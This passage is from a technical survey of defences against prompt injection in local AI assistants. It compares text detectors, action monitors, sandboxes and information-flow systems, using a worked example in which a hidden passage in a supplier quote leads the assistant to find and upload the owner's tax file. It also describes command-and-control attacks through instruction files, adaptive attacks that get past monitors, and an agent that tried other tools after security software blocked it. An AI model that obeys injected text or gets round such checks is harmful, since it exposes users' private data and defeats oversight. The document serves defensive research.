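A proof checker has verified the theory, but the theory applies to few of the detectors in use. It excludes blocklists, classifiers that give a yes-or-no answer, filters on the model's output, human review and systems that can reject a prompt. Pattern rules, Prompt Guard and DataSentinel can reject a document, so the trilemma does not limit them. SONAR and Rennervate probably also fall outside the main theorem, because they delete whole passages, which is an abrupt change. The theorem is most relevant to a system that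 lightly paraphrases everything.

A separate result covers finite sets of prompts and does not require continuity. It shows that if a wrapper leaves safe prompts alone and makes every output safe, it must sometimes turn two different prompts into the same one, which loses information. This loss need not be a problem, since a filter that turns the third quote into the version without the hidden passage loses only the attack. The difficulty that Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian describe is more serious for supplier quotes and e-mails, because the defender may not know which information to remove.

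### Why the user's intent matters

A detector that reads the text can still stop crude attacks before they reach the model, and it can find hidden text that a person would miss. An alert can be useful even if it doesn't block the file. For instance, the assistant could continue with the summary but ask the owner before sending anything, so a false alarm would lead to at most one question. A clean result is much weaker evidence than an alert, because an adaptive attacker may have revised the text until it passed.

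Some of the best evidence that text alone is not enough to detect injections comes from an experiment without an attacker. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian wrote 100 e-mail threads in which a colleague asked the assistant to do a task the user had authorised and to send an outside contact a message the user had not approved. GPT-5.2 sent the message in 65% of cases, GPT-5.4 in 34% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 6%. When the user added that outside messages needed their approval, the rates for the same e-mails fell to 12% for GPT-5.2 and zero for the other two.

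Giving a detector the user's request helps only if the detector has learned how the request relates to the document. Liu supplied the request to Sheltron, a small classifier that can accept it, although its documentation does not describe this use. On AgentDojo, the false-alarm rate rose from 11% to 26%, and with that rate fixed at 1%, the share of injections caught fell from 20% to 9%.

Suppose a supplier's quote asks for a copy of the customer's tax certificate, which some suppliers need to open an account. If the owner asked the assistant to open the account, sending the certificate may be part of the job. If the owner asked only for a summary of prices, the assistant should mention the request and send nothing. A detector that reads only the quote can't tell which task the owner gave the assistant.

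## Detecting injections by watching what the assistant does

Behaviour-based detection judges an assistant by its actions instead of by the text it reads. A dishonest supplier can word the hidden passage in the third quote in countless ways, but the assistant still has to find the tax file and send it. Its tool calls would leave a log roughly like this:

```
1  list_folder   Quotes
2  read_file     Quotes/quote-1
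3  read_file     Quotes/quote-2
4  read_file     Quotes/quote-3    (hidden passage enters the context)
5  search_files  "tax return"
6  upload_file   tax-return, to an outside address
7  read_file     Quotes/quote-4
8  write_file    Quotes/summary
```

The theft consists of lines 5 and 6. Anyone who knew that the owner had asked for a summary of the quotes would find those lines odd, but most security software on a personal computer has no record of that request.

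### What endpoint security looks for

Endpoint security products protect individual computers by comparing files with known malicious ones. They also watch for unusual relationships between programs, such as a word processor that starts a command shell, and for changes in privilege, such as a program that gains administrator rights.

The log contains none of these signs. The assistant is an approved program, it opens files that the owner's account may open, and it never needs more rights than it started with. Hand (2025) points out in *The Era of Semantic Security* that an assistant looking for a draft in the Downloads folder makes the same requests to the operating system as one stealing documents from it. Hand, who works for the endpoint security company Origin, concludes that defenders have to reason about context and intent, including whether the user requested the access.

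Endpoint products raise alerts about assistants, but often for harmless work. Sophos' *When AI agents look like attackers* (2026) analyses a week of alerts from Windows computers in June 2026. Of the alerts for blocked assistant actions, counted per computer, 56.2% concerned access to credentials. The most common rule in that group stops programs from decrypting credentials saved in a browser, and a popular browsing skill for Claude Code decrypts them as part of its normal work. Sophos considers this almost certainly harmless but still thinks the rule should block it. Assistants' network connections also trigger many rules that only log the activity, and the upload in line 6 might only be logged too.

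The security company Elastic describes a case from July 2026 in which a coding assistant set up a connection that could expose a local administration page to the internet. Elastic advises treating this as serious even when it looks like careless programming. The alert is hard to validate because the program that opened the connection is trusted and the service it used has legitimate uses.

Matching known patterns works poorly on skills too. *The Devil Wears Markdown* (2026) tested several scanners on 80 malicious and 60 harmless skills. YARA, a standard pattern-matching tool, caught 91% of the malicious skills but also flagged 49 of the harmless ones. A system that also ran each skill under restrictions and had a language model weigh the evidence caught 85% and flagged five harmless ones. Its developers have not yet tested it against adaptive attackers.

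Some products can now list the assistants on a computer. According to *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026), Microsoft Defender identifies an assistant by detecting the assistant's running process. A company needs such a list before it can monitor its assistants, but the list does not show whether an assistant is doing something outside the user's task.

### Malware written in ordinary language

*The Promptware Kill Chain* (2026) defines promptware as prompts that behave like malware by abusing an application's context, permissions and functions. It divides an attack into seven stages: initial access through prompt injection, privilege escalation through jailbreaking, reconnaissance, persistence, command and control, movement to other systems or users, and the final harmful action. An attack can skip some of these stages, and the theft of the tax file needs only the injection, the search and the upload.

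Turner (2026), in *Brainworm*, demonstrated persistence and command and control on a personal computer using text in an instruction file. Turner, who also works for Origin, calls this semantic malware. When the user began a session, Claude Code connected to a server that Turner controlled, waited for orders in plain English and carried them out, including a survey of the local network. Claude Code used only its own tools, and the attack put no malicious program or script on the disk.

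Turner argues that most existing defences are irrelevant because they assume that malware runs its own code. This is convincing for file scanning but goes too far for network monitoring. Brainworm repeatedly contacts its server for new orders, as Turner acknowledges conventional malware does. A security product might notice these connections even if it could not interpret the instruction file, though Turner reports no test against an endpoint product. Turner also calls Brainworm loud, because the user can see its activity on the screen and Claude's safeguards sometimes stop it. The theft of the tax file would be harder to notice because it needs only one upload.

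### Checking each action against the request

The most direct behavioural method compares each tool call with what the user asked for. Jia, Qin and colleagues (2024), in *The Task Shield*, use a language model to do this:

1. The model extracts the instructions in the user's message, then those in every later message, including the contents of files.
2. It scores from 0 to 1 how much each later instruction or tool call contributes to each of the user's instructions, and software adds up the scores.
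3. If the total for a tool call is 0, the software blocks the call and reminds the assistant of the user's task.

Opening the fourth quote should score high, and searching for a tax return should score 0. Steps that might help, such as looking through recent files for a document the user mentioned, get a score in between.

On AgentDojo with GPT-4o, Task Shield cut the success rate of the strongest attack from 47.7% to 2.1%. With no attack present, the assistant completed 73% of tasks with Task Shield and 69% without it, so the checks did not noticeably disrupt normal work. But the attacks were fixed texts, and Jia and colleagues acknowledge that adaptive attackers could do better. They also tested only one benchmark and one family of models because of the cost of the extra model queries. Because only a score of 0 counts as a diversion, an attacker might succeed by making the harmful call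 look slightly useful.

Meta's AlignmentCheck, part of the toolkit described in *LlamaFirewall* (2025), compares the assistant's whole sequence of actions with the user's goal, so it could reveal a diversion even when each step looks reasonable by itself. On Meta's own benchmark, it caught over 80% of diversions and raised false alarms in under 4% of harmless cases. Those results required a large model such as Llama 3.3 70B, and Meta describes AlignmentCheck as experimental.

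A monitor can prevent a lot of useful work. In a more recent test, Ahad, Hossain and colleagues (2026, *Influence Is Not Authority*) tried AgentWatcher, which uses a language model to reason about the text that influenced an action. It lowered the attack success rate from 16% to 0%, but task completion fell from 60% to 28%.

### Running the step again

Instead of judging whether a tool call fits the request, software can change the context and see whether the model still makes the same call. Zhu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *MELON*, hide the user's request:

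1. The assistant proposes its next tool call as usual.
2. The same model receives only the tool outputs so far, with a neutral request to summarise them and carry out any instructions they contain.
3. Software saves any tool calls from this second run and compares them with the assistant's proposed call. If two are similar enough, it stops the assistant.

After line 4, the second run should also produce a search for the tax file, although it never received the owner's request. That would be strong evidence that the search came from the quote. The second run has no other task to finish, so it may reach the attacker's task sooner than the real run. The software therefore keeps the saved calls for later steps.

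MELON reduced the average success rate of four kinds of attack on GPT-4o from 16.1% to 0.24%, but it required about twice as many model calls. It also raised false alarms on 9 of 97 harmless tasks, and the share of tasks completed when there was no attack fell from 80% to 68%. The attacks in this test were fixed texts. When Nasr and colleagues tested MELON on Llama 3.3 70B with an adaptive attacker, the attacker succeeded 76% of the time, even though it did not know that MELON was in use.

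Zhu and colleagues also offer a mathematical guarantee for a version with many second runs, each with a different neutral request. Suppose harmless actions get an average similarity score μ, which is below the alarm threshold θ. With n runs, the chance of a false alarm is at most

exp(−2n(θ − μ)²).

With μ = 0.3, θ = 0.5 and n = 100, the formula gives exp(−8), or about 0.03%. A matching formula covers missed attacks. Both formulas hold only if the runs err independently, which is unlikely when the same model reads the same hostile text every time. An attacker can also look for text that lowers an attack's similarity score, in which case more runs would not help. A hundred extra runs at every step would also take a great deal of compute.

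*AttriGuard* (He, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) keeps the request and weakens the file's influence instead. A language model rewrites each tool output to preserve the facts but remove wording that might steer the assistant. It turns code-like structures into sentences, changes commands into reports of what the text contains, and tones down reasons why an action is necessary. The assistant's model then repeats its latest step with the rewritten outputs. Its earlier actions stay the same, so a change in the next tool call probably comes from the rewriting.

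Ideally, the defender would measure

control effect = log(p / p₀),

where p is the probability of a tool call with the original text and p₀ is its probability with the steering removed. Suppose the tax search has a probability of 60% after the original quote and 1% after the rewritten one. Its control effect is log 60, or about 4.1. If the probability of opening the fourth quote rises from 40% to 90%, the control effect of that call is −0.8. Commercial models often do not reveal these probabilities, so AttriGuard checks whether the call appears again. It blocks the call if the second run does not use the same tool. If the tool is the same but the details differ, a language model decides whether the call still fits the request. The assistant itself continues to work from the original quotes, so the rewriting cannot corrupt the prices in its summary.

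AttriGuard stopped every fixed attack in its developers' tests on four models. It used about twice as many tokens and reduced task completion by about 3%. Adaptive attackers who knew how it worked succeeded 6.6% of the time on Gemini 2.5, compared with 29.5–82.0% against other defences that had done well on fixed attacks. This suggests that a well-designed behavioural check can be much harder to defeat than a text detector.

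AttriGuard did less well in an independent test by Ahad and colleagues. They built 24 cases in which the user authorised an action, such as a transfer to Alice, and paired each with an unauthorised version, such as a transfer to Mallory. AttriGuard blocked 47.1% of the authorised actions and 36.3% of the unauthorised ones, a difference that could be due to chance. More than half of the unauthorised actions passed automatically without reaching the stricter check. However, in a separate experiment on 14 tasks that were more realistic, AttriGuard cut the rate of unauthorised outcomes from 24.3% to 2.9% when outside text conflicted with the request. It can therefore prevent harm even though it does not reliably distinguish authorised actions from unauthorised ones.

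### Tracing an action to its source

*From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey of tracing methods, says the key question is whether malicious content influenced a later tool call, argument or memory update. *CausalArmor* (Kim, Parmar and colleagues, 2026) checks for such influence before the assistant acts. It estimates how much each part of the context supports a sensitive action, and treats the action as suspect if a document or tool output contributes more than the user's request.

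But legitimate content also influences actions. In the transfer to Alice, the user might supply the account number or leave the assistant to look it up with a banking tool, and the payment is the same either way. Ahad and colleagues reconstructed CausalArmor's measure from its published description and found that moving the number from the request to the tool's output made the payment look more like an attack in all 24 cases. On average, this harmless change affected the score more than replacing Alice with an unauthorised recipient did. A summary of supplier quotes raises the same problem, because every price in it should come from a quote.

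Tracing can also help after an attack. Yao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *AgentTracer*, start from an action that someone has already found suspicious, such as the upload in line 6:

1. The system finds the user's request that most closely preceded the action.
2. It uses the assistant's written reasoning to connect each tool call to the earlier results that led to it.
3. It compares each call with what the request permits, including the kind of action, its target and any conditions.
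4. It follows the unauthorised calls backwards until it reaches content from outside. Here that should be line 4, where the third quote entered the context.

Yao and colleagues tested AgentTracer on 600 successful attacks, with their logs mixed into a history of 9,000 normal tool calls. It found the exact point of entry in 94% of cases. In a smaller test, accuracy was 91%, but fell to 64% when a language model judged whether each call fitted the request without the structured list of permissions. The attacks came from existing benchmarks, so the results do not show how well AgentTracer works when an attacker tries to mislead it. Analysing the whole history took 31% more time and 51% more tokens than analysing only the relevant part.

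The team also checked 394 steps from sessions with no injection. The system wrongly flagged 13 steps, or 3.5% of the legitimate ones. Another 25 steps departed from the user's request, although nobody had attacked the assistant. A correct alert may therefore indicate an ordinary mistake rather than an attack.

### Comparing sessions with a normal baseline

A monitor can also learn what normal sessions look like and flag those that differ. If the owner's earlier summaries never involved files outside the Quotes folder, the search in line 5 would stand out.

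*Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic* (2026) describes two earlier systems. One, TraceAegis, achieved an F1 score above 0.94, where 1 would mean that it caught every attack and raised no false alarms, but it requires labelled templates for each scenario. The other, a classifier tested on 35,000 artificial sessions, wrongly flagged 66.7% of harmless data.

This approach suits a company assistant that processes the same kind of form all day. It is less suited to a personal assistant, which may summarise quotes one week and prepare a tax return the next, so a search for tax records is sometimes what the owner wants.

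### Where the alerts should appear

The table shows what each method should do with the log of the supplier quotes if it works as designed.

| Method | Expected alert |
|---|---|
| Endpoint security | Probably none, or a low-priority record of the connection in line 6 |
| Task Shield and AlignmentCheck | Line 5, because a search for tax records does not help with the summary |
| MELON | Line 5, because the same search appears when the request is hidden |
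| AttriGuard | Line 5, because the search disappears when the quote's wording is weaker |
| CausalArmor | Line 6, or line 5 if the search counts as a sensitive action |
| Comparison with normal sessions | Line 5, if earlier summaries stayed within the folder |
| AgentTracer | None by itself, but an investigation of line 6 should lead back to line 4 |

### Records a defender needs

David C advises developers to log enough to identify suspicious activity, potentially including the model's full input and output. For a local assistant, useful records would include:

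- The model's full inputs and outputs, including the user's request, the contents of files and any written reasoning. Without the request, an investigator can't tell whether the search in line 5 was legitimate.
- Every tool call with its arguments and result, including calls that failed. The name of the upload tool alone does not reveal which file it sent.
- The origin of each file, such as the e-mail it arrived with. For memory and instruction files, the log should also identify the session that last changed them. Yao and colleagues traced attacks across sessions with over 85% accuracy in an early trial of 45 cases.
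- Network destinations, including the account that received the data. In the Claude Cowork attack, only the account would have revealed the theft.
- The programs that each tool call starts. A script can open files and send data without any further tool calls, and AgentTracer cannot follow it without records from the operating system.

The assistant must not be able to change the log, because an attacker could use the assistant to delete the evidence. A complete log would also contain the text of any private file the assistant had read, so it needs as much protection as those files.

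### Failed calls as an early sign

David C suggests watching for failed tool calls because an attacker will probably have to refine the attack. Hofer and colleagues used an automated attacker that revised its text after each attempt, based on the assistant's reply and tool calls. Their attacks did not transfer from small models to GPT-5, so an attacker may also need to practise on the target model.

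Suppose an early version of the third quote gives the wrong location for the tax file. The assistant tries to open the file, the call fails, and the owner still gets a normal summary. A defender who notices the failed call could warn the owner before the supplier sends a corrected version. But an attacker who practises on their own copy of the assistant, as Zenity did with Comet, leaves no failed calls on the victim's computer.

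Failures are also common in harmless work. In one case from Sophos, Codex tried to download Python from its official website with a Windows tool that attackers often misuse. When security software blocked the attempt, Codex tried several variations and then switched to another such tool. Sophos notes that such changes of method used to help distinguish a human intruder from a simple script.

The number of failed calls is weak evidence of an injection. A single failed attempt to open tax records while summarising quotes is more suspicious than several failed attempts to install Python for a programming task. AgentTracer leaves failed calls out of its analysis, so a defender who uses it would have to check them separately.

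### When the attack fits the task

Behavioural methods need a visible difference between the user's task and the attacker's. If the third quote contains only a false price for a competitor, the log has no search or upload, only calls the owner would expect. A false account number in an invoice is also hard to catch. Zhu and colleagues examined 66 attacks that got past MELON and found that 48 achieved their goal through the assistant's reply instead of a tool call. The AttriGuard paper explicitly excludes such attacks from its scope.

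Open-ended requests cause a different problem. If a user asks the assistant to do everything on a to-do list, the list is supposed to determine its actions. Task Shield accepts the items because they contribute to the request, but MELON raises an alarm. Such requests account for all nine of MELON's false alarms on harmless tasks. Zhu and colleagues argue that these alarms point to a real risk because anyone who can edit the list can control the assistant. That is reasonable if strangers can edit the list, but not if the user wrote it. AttriGuard's developers exclude cases where the user lets a file fully determine the harmful action.

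AgentTracer's rules are a compromise. If the user asks the assistant to pay the bill in a file, the file may supply the payee and the amount but cannot add other tasks. This would prevent instructions in the bill from triggering a search for tax records, but the assistant would still pay a forged bill.

### Late alerts and monitors that read hostile text

An alert after line 6 comes too late to keep the tax file private. Task Shield, MELON and AttriGuard check a tool call before the program runs it, so they can prevent the upload. AgentTracer works afterwards and can help the owner find other affected files or cancel a stolen password. An assistant with a shell tool can search for a file and send it in a single command, so a monitor that waits for a second suspicious call may be too late to stop the upload.

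Like the judges that screen documents, many monitors are language models that read the attacker's text. Task Shield's model reads the third quote to extract its instructions, and AttriGuard's model reads it to rewrite it. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* argues that defences, including Task Shield, fail when their decisions depend on text the attacker controls instead of on whether the next action follows from the user's task. This criticism seems partly unfair to Task Shield, which scores each tool call against the user's request, although the model that gives the score also has to interpret the attacker's text.

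Developers can reduce this exposure by showing the monitor less. AttriGuard's final judge receives only the user's request, the proposed call and the corresponding calls from the second run. An attacker can still influence a call's arguments, but has much less room to persuade the judge than with a whole document. Adaptive attackers still succeeded about one time in fifteen, so an owner with valuable files would also want a fixed rule that blocks the upload whatever the monitor decides.

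## Limiting damage with rules outside the model

An owner with valuable files could assume that some injection will eventually succeed, and focus more on limiting the harm than on detecting the attack. David C advises developers to rely mainly on deterministic safeguards instead of just trying to keep malicious text away from the model. Ordinary software with no language model in it enforces these safeguards, for example by blocking a network address, and the model's output cannot override them.

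Willison (2025) argues in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* that catching 99% of attacks is a failing grade in application security, because attackers will look for the other 1%. Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) doubt in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* that general-purpose assistants built on current models can offer reliable safety guarantees. They propose restricting assistants so that untrusted text cannot trigger any harmful action once the model has read it.

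### Restricting folders, connections and tools

The simplest limit outside the model is a sandbox. For the supplier quotes, the operating system could let the assistant read the Quotes folder, write one summary file and make no network connections of its own. A search for the tax file would then find nothing, however persuasive the hidden passage was. This follows the principle of least privilege, which gives a program only the access its task requires. A read-only mode is stricter and would be enough if the owner only wanted to know which supplier was cheapest.

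A sandbox whose permissions stay fixed for a whole session has to allow everything the session might need. David C recommends a rule that came out of an exchange between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista: when a model processes text from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's. A company would not let a stranger who e-mails it use its internal tools, so a model reading the stranger's e-mail should not have access to them either.

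Taken literally, this rule would prevent the summary, because the third supplier has no right to read the other quotes. A more practical version removes a fixed list of tools. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) describes a monitor that keeps a set C of the tools the assistant may use. When the assistant reads untrusted text, the set becomes

C_new = C − R,

where R is the set of tools to revoke. Suppose the assistant starts with tools for reading quotes, writing the summary, searching the computer and uploading files, and R contains searching and uploading. Once the assistant has opened the first quote, it can only read quotes and write the summary. Software refuses the search for the tax file whether or not the model noticed anything odd. In this design, trusted input can grant tools again, but the hostile text may still be in the context at that point, so it would be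 safer to start a new session.

### Asking the user

Many assistants ask the user to approve risky actions. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn that if a desktop assistant for finding and organising files asked about every command, users would have to approve many they did not understand, and an attacker could probably make a harmful command look safe. Claude Code's users already approve almost every request. Even experts make mistakes when they are tired, and Willison mentions Troy Hunt, a security researcher who fell for a phishing message while jet-lagged.

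Approval is more useful when requests are rare and concern something the user can judge. A user can answer "Send tax-return to this new address?" much more easily than decide whether to run a long shell command. Ordinary software, rather than the model, should write the request, because a misled model may also mislead the user. Three coding assistants did this when they attributed an attacker's command to a project's maintainer. Even a correct request can omit something important. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn that an injection could hide private data in an e-mail as characters that do not appear on the screen.

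### Separating planning from reading

An assistant can also commit to a plan before it reads any untrusted text. For the supplier quotes, the plan would be to read the four files and write the summary. Software would run only those steps, so text in the third quote could not add a search or an upload.

The plan has to specify both which tools the assistant may use and which files each tool may use. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues note that if the plan permits general commands for finding and moving files without specifying the files, injected instructions could make the assistant use those commands to copy sensitive files to a public network drive. Even a precise plan does not stop a hostile quote from changing what the assistant writes in the summary.

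Using a separate model for each document reduces this problem. Each model reads one quote and returns only a price and a delivery time, and ordinary software puts the results in a table. The third supplier can still lie about its own price, but it cannot change a competitor's price, because the model reading its quote fills in only that supplier's row.

*The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (Willison, 2023) proposes a more general design with two models. A planning model uses tools, and untrusted text goes only to a separate reading model that has none. The software stores the reading model's answers in named variables, such as `summary-1`. The planning model can then instruct the software to save `summary-1` to a file without receiving its contents.

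### How CaMeL blocks an e-mail

The two-model design is vulnerable when the reading model supplies an important detail, such as an e-mail address. An injection can make the reading model return the attacker's address, which the planning model will then use without seeing it. CaMeL, a system that researchers at Google and ETH Zurich published in 2025, counters this by tracking where each value came from.

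CaMeL's planning model turns the user's request into a program in a restricted form of Python, and a special interpreter runs it. Suppose the owner asks the assistant to send an order form to the third supplier, whose address is in the quote. In simplified form, the program might be:

```
quote   = read_file("Quotes/quote-3")
address = ask_reader("Find the supplier's e-mail address", quote)
form    = read_file("Orders/order-form")
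send_email(to=address, attachment=form)
```

The planning model has seen only the owner's request when it writes this. If the hidden passage in the quote tries to redirect the order form to an attacker, the program runs as follows:

1. The interpreter stores the text of the quote in `quote` and labels it as coming from an untrusted file. The planning model does not receive the text.
2. The reading model looks for the supplier's address, but the hidden passage misleads it into returning the attacker's. The answer passes a format check because it is a valid e-mail address.
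3. The interpreter derived `address` from `quote`, so `address` gets the untrusted label too.
4. The interpreter loads the order form, which the owner wrote, and labels it as the owner's.
5. Before sending the e-mail, the interpreter runs the security policy for `send_email`. As *CaMeLoT* (2026) explains, such a policy is a Python function that inspects the call and its arguments, then allows or denies it and gives a reason. Here the policy requires a recipient the owner already trusts. The attacker's address is not one, so **the policy denies the call and the form stays on the computer**.
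6. The software can then ask the owner whether to send the form to this address, and explain that the address came from the third quote.

CaMeL stopped the e-mail without checking whether the address was genuine. It would also have stopped an e-mail to a genuine address that was new to the owner, because the policy does not allow an outside document alone to determine the recipient. If the hidden passage had instead contained a request for the tax file, the policy would have had nothing to block, because no line of the program opens that file.

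Adding the same policy to an ordinary assistant would not be enough. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) points out that the check would always fail, because once a single model has read untrusted text, that text could have influenced every argument the model writes. In CaMeL, by contrast, a recipient the owner named in the request would keep its trusted label.

Willison notes that this design could also improve privacy. The reading model can be small enough to run on the user's computer, so the company that runs the planning model would not see the files' contents.

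A complete plan is harder to write for an assistant that operates a whole computer, because the operating system can be in so many states that the planning model has to prepare for far more possibilities. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026), plans for such an assistant averaged 41 tool calls and 40 branches, which are points where the program chooses between different steps. CaMeL's plans for AgentDojo averaged about five tool calls and four branches.

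### Tracking trust and secrecy with FIDES

FIDES, a system from Microsoft, applies information-flow control, which labels data and restricts where it can go. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, give each piece of data two labels. One records whether the data is trusted, and the other lists who may read it. If the assistant combines two pieces of data, the result is trusted only if both were, and its permitted readers are

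readers(x and y) = readers(x) ∩ readers(y),

meaning the people who may read both. If the owner and an accountant may read the tax file, and the owner and a business partner may read the supplier summary, only the owner may read a document that draws on both.

FIDES can then enforce two rules. The assistant may take a consequential action, such as making a payment, only if neither the decision to act nor the action's arguments depend on untrusted data. It may send information only to people on the reader list. Either rule would stop the theft of the tax file, because the hidden passage influenced the decision to upload the file and the attacker is not on its reader list. Both rules allow the assistant to send the file to the accountant if the owner asks before the assistant has read anything untrusted.

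Without further measures, opening one supplier's quote would make the whole context untrusted and block most later actions. FIDES therefore hides untrusted text in variables, as the two-model design does, but leaves trusted results visible to the planning model. It can also send the reading model a yes-or-no question, such as whether an e-mail contains a meeting request, and pass the answer to the planning model without the e-mail's text.

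In tests on AgentDojo with GPT-4o, 152 attacks succeeded against an ordinary assistant, 21 against FIDES with its rules switched off, and none with the rules on. These figures exclude cases that the researchers judged harmless or wrongly scored. But the attacks were fixed texts, and the researchers marked as untrusted exactly the fields that the benchmark's attacks used. The result shows that the rules work when the labels are right, but a real user would not know in advance where the attacks were.

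### Passing on only numbers and fixed choices

*Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* (Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues, 2025) describes a system in which the reading model can send information to the planning model only as numbers, true-or-false values or choices from a fixed set of options. None of these can express a new command. The system also limits the length of lists, since a long series of numbers could encode text.

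Three assistants use this design. In a shopping assistant, the reading model gives each product review two scores from 0 to 10, for how favourable and how relevant it is. The planning model receives the median scores, so one hostile review has little effect. In a calendar assistant, the reading model selects meeting times from a fixed list. In a bug-fixing assistant, it reduces a bug report to a category and the file and line numbers of suspicious code.

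The attack success rate fell to zero in all three cases, as the design guarantees for injected commands. But the bug-fixing assistant solved far fewer problems, because the wording of a bug report often helps with the repair. Developers also have to choose a suitable set of values for each type of task. A false bug report can still direct the assistant to the wrong code, and even a yes-or-no answer can be dangerous if the question is whether someone has approved a payment.

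### Testing an outside limit against an adaptive attack

Many text detectors looked strong until researchers tested them with adaptive attacks. Narisetty and colleagues warn that limits enforced outside the model could also prove weaker than they look, because most of the evidence for them comes from fixed attacks. In June 2026, they tested one such system, Progent, against an attack designed for it.

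Progent checks each tool call against rules about which tools and arguments the assistant may use. Ordinary software enforces the rules, but a language model writes them for each task. In the default configuration, this model can also relax the rules after seeing what a tool returns, which gives an attacker a way to influence them. The adaptive attack therefore presented the harmful action as a necessary step that someone had already authorised.

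The researchers used Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, both to act as the assistant and to write the rules. They took the first eight user tasks from each of three AgentDojo environments, combined them with all the attacks for that environment and ran the experiment three times. The table gives the average attack success rates.

| Environment | No defence, standard attack | Progent, standard attack | Progent, adaptive attack |
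|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | 19.0% | 1.9% | 3.7% |
| Slack | 58.3% | 10.8% | 4.2% |
| Workspace | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Average | 25.8% | 4.2% | 2.6% |

Progent clearly made the standard attacks succeed less often. The adaptive attack had an even lower average success rate, perhaps because its milder wording was also less likely to persuade the assistant. That low rate may therefore be due more to the attack's wording than to Progent. The workspace results can't be used to judge Progent, because the model did not follow those injections even without a defence.

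Narisetty and colleagues, whose company builds security tools on this approach, acknowledge that one handwritten attack on one small model cannot settle the question. They did not use automated search to improve the attack or try to achieve the attacker's goal using only tools that Progent permitted.

### How many tasks the assistants still complete

Rules outside the model can also block the user's own work. The next table compares several systems with and without their defences. The false-facts tests come from *Beyond Instruction Override* (Zhang, Bertran and colleagues, 2026), an Amazon study.

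| Defence | Test | Attack success without defence | Attack success with defence | Tasks completed without defence | Tasks completed with defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FIDES | AgentDojo | 152 attacks | 0 attacks | 84% | 50% |
| CaMeL | AgentDojo | not given | 0 attacks | 84% | 77% |
| CaMeL | False facts | 17.0% | 1.3% | 95.3% | 13.3% |
| Progent | Part of AgentDojo | 25.8% | 4.2% | 45.2% | 27.1% |
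| Progent | False facts | 17.0% | 15.4% | 95.3% | 74.9% |
| Type-directed separation | Shopping | 31.7% | 0% | 21.8% | 22.4% |
| Type-directed separation | Calendar | 63.0% | 0% | 90.0% | 91.0% |
| Type-directed separation | Bug fixing | 98.9% | 0% | 68.3% | 45.0% |

The completion rates for CaMeL and Progent on AgentDojo are from tests with attacks, and the others are from tests without them. The FIDES rates are averages over four environments. Costa and colleagues also applied similar rules to an ordinary assistant that did not hide untrusted text. It completed only 42% of tasks, so hiding the text recovered some of the lost usefulness. The defences also need more computation. CaMeL used almost three times as many tokens on AgentDojo, and Progent needed about 15 times as many model calls per task in the test by Narisetty and colleagues.

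In the tests by Zhang and colleagues, the attacker tampers with the user's own task instead of adding another one. For instance, a buyer in a dispute cites a false refund policy in their evidence to raise the refund from $899.99 to $1,074.99. Progent helped little, because the assistant needed the refund tool anyway. It blocked only 8 of the 116 harmful calls that two of the models made. CaMeL stopped most of these attacks, but it completed so few tasks that much of its protection may have come from doing very little. Its completion rate was far higher on AgentDojo, so the rate depends on the tasks and on how the policies are written.

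A detector did surprisingly well in the same study. The detector, part of a system called DRIFT, uses a language model to find and remove injections from tool output. It reduced attack success from 17.0% to 6.6%, and the assistants still completed 98% of tasks. This is good evidence that detection is worth using when the harmful action is one the task normally needs. But injections that made false claims about the current situation still succeeded 12.1% of the time, and the attackers had not optimised their text against DRIFT.

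Rules about individual tool calls may also work poorly when the assistant's main tool is a shell. *INFUSE* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) adapted CaMeL and Progent to check shell commands and found no measurable reduction in attack success on any of five models. With Progent, task completion on Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite fell from 71.5% to 25.5%. In the same study, SecAlign training cut attack success on two Llama models by 55% and 74%.

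Nguyen and colleagues limit their conclusion to their own adaptations, which did not reproduce the full systems. A shell offers many ways to do the same thing, so restricting which files and addresses it can reach probably makes more sense than judging each command.

### Objections to relying on outside limits

Many useful tasks depend on what a document says. For example, several of AgentDojo's banking tasks require the assistant to read a file and follow its instructions, and FIDES blocks this by design. The assistant could ask the user to approve such actions, but frequent requests would encourage people to approve without reading. Narisetty and colleagues regard these tasks as the deepest open problem for rules outside the model, because nobody has a principled account of which ones can be made secure.

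Zhang and colleagues suggest accepting each important argument only from a source with the authority to set it. In the refund case, the amount would have to come from the platform's order record, whatever the buyer wrote. An assistant paying an invoice could take the account number from the owner's own records. This would stop a forged invoice from redirecting a payment meant for a known supplier, but the owner would still have to check a new supplier's details some other way.

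Data can also leave through a permitted route, as when Claude Cowork uploaded a file to an attacker's account on an approved service. Less obvious routes are harder to close. Suppose an assistant visits one of two permitted websites depending on whether the owner's income is above a certain amount. Someone who can see which site it visited learns something about the tax file, even though the assistant never sent any of the file's text. FIDES does not prevent such leaks, and Narisetty and colleagues note that CaMeL's developers demonstrated two similar ones in their own system. These leaks usually reveal much less than an upload of the whole file, and denying the assistant access to the tax file prevents it from leaking the file's contents this way.

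Labels record where information came from, but not whether it is true. A correctly labelled quote can still contain a false delivery date, and CaMeL does not try to prevent misleading summaries. Labels can also be wrong. A system that trusts everything the user enters will also trust text the user pastes from a website. According to Narisetty and colleagues, the deployed form of FIDES treats data as trusted if a developer forgets to label it. A local assistant would be safer if it treated every file, including any CLAUDE.md that came with a download, as untrusted unless the owner has said otherwise.

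### An order of work for a local assistant

Someone setting up an assistant on their own computer can deal with the largest risks first:

1. Choose the folders. Put copies of the files for the task in a separate folder, and give the assistant access to that folder only. Make the originals read-only if the assistant has to use them directly. Keep tax records, saved passwords and SSH keys out of reach, and back up anything the assistant can change.
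2. Treat instruction files, skills, scripts, settings and saved memory as code, because they can affect what the assistant does later. Read those from other people before using them, and don't let the assistant change them without review.
3. Turn off network access unless the task needs it. If it does, permit only specific addresses, and check what each service lets the assistant do and whose account it would use.
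4. Block actions the task never requires. Ask for approval before the assistant sends information, makes a payment, deletes files or installs software, and show the user the exact file, amount or destination.
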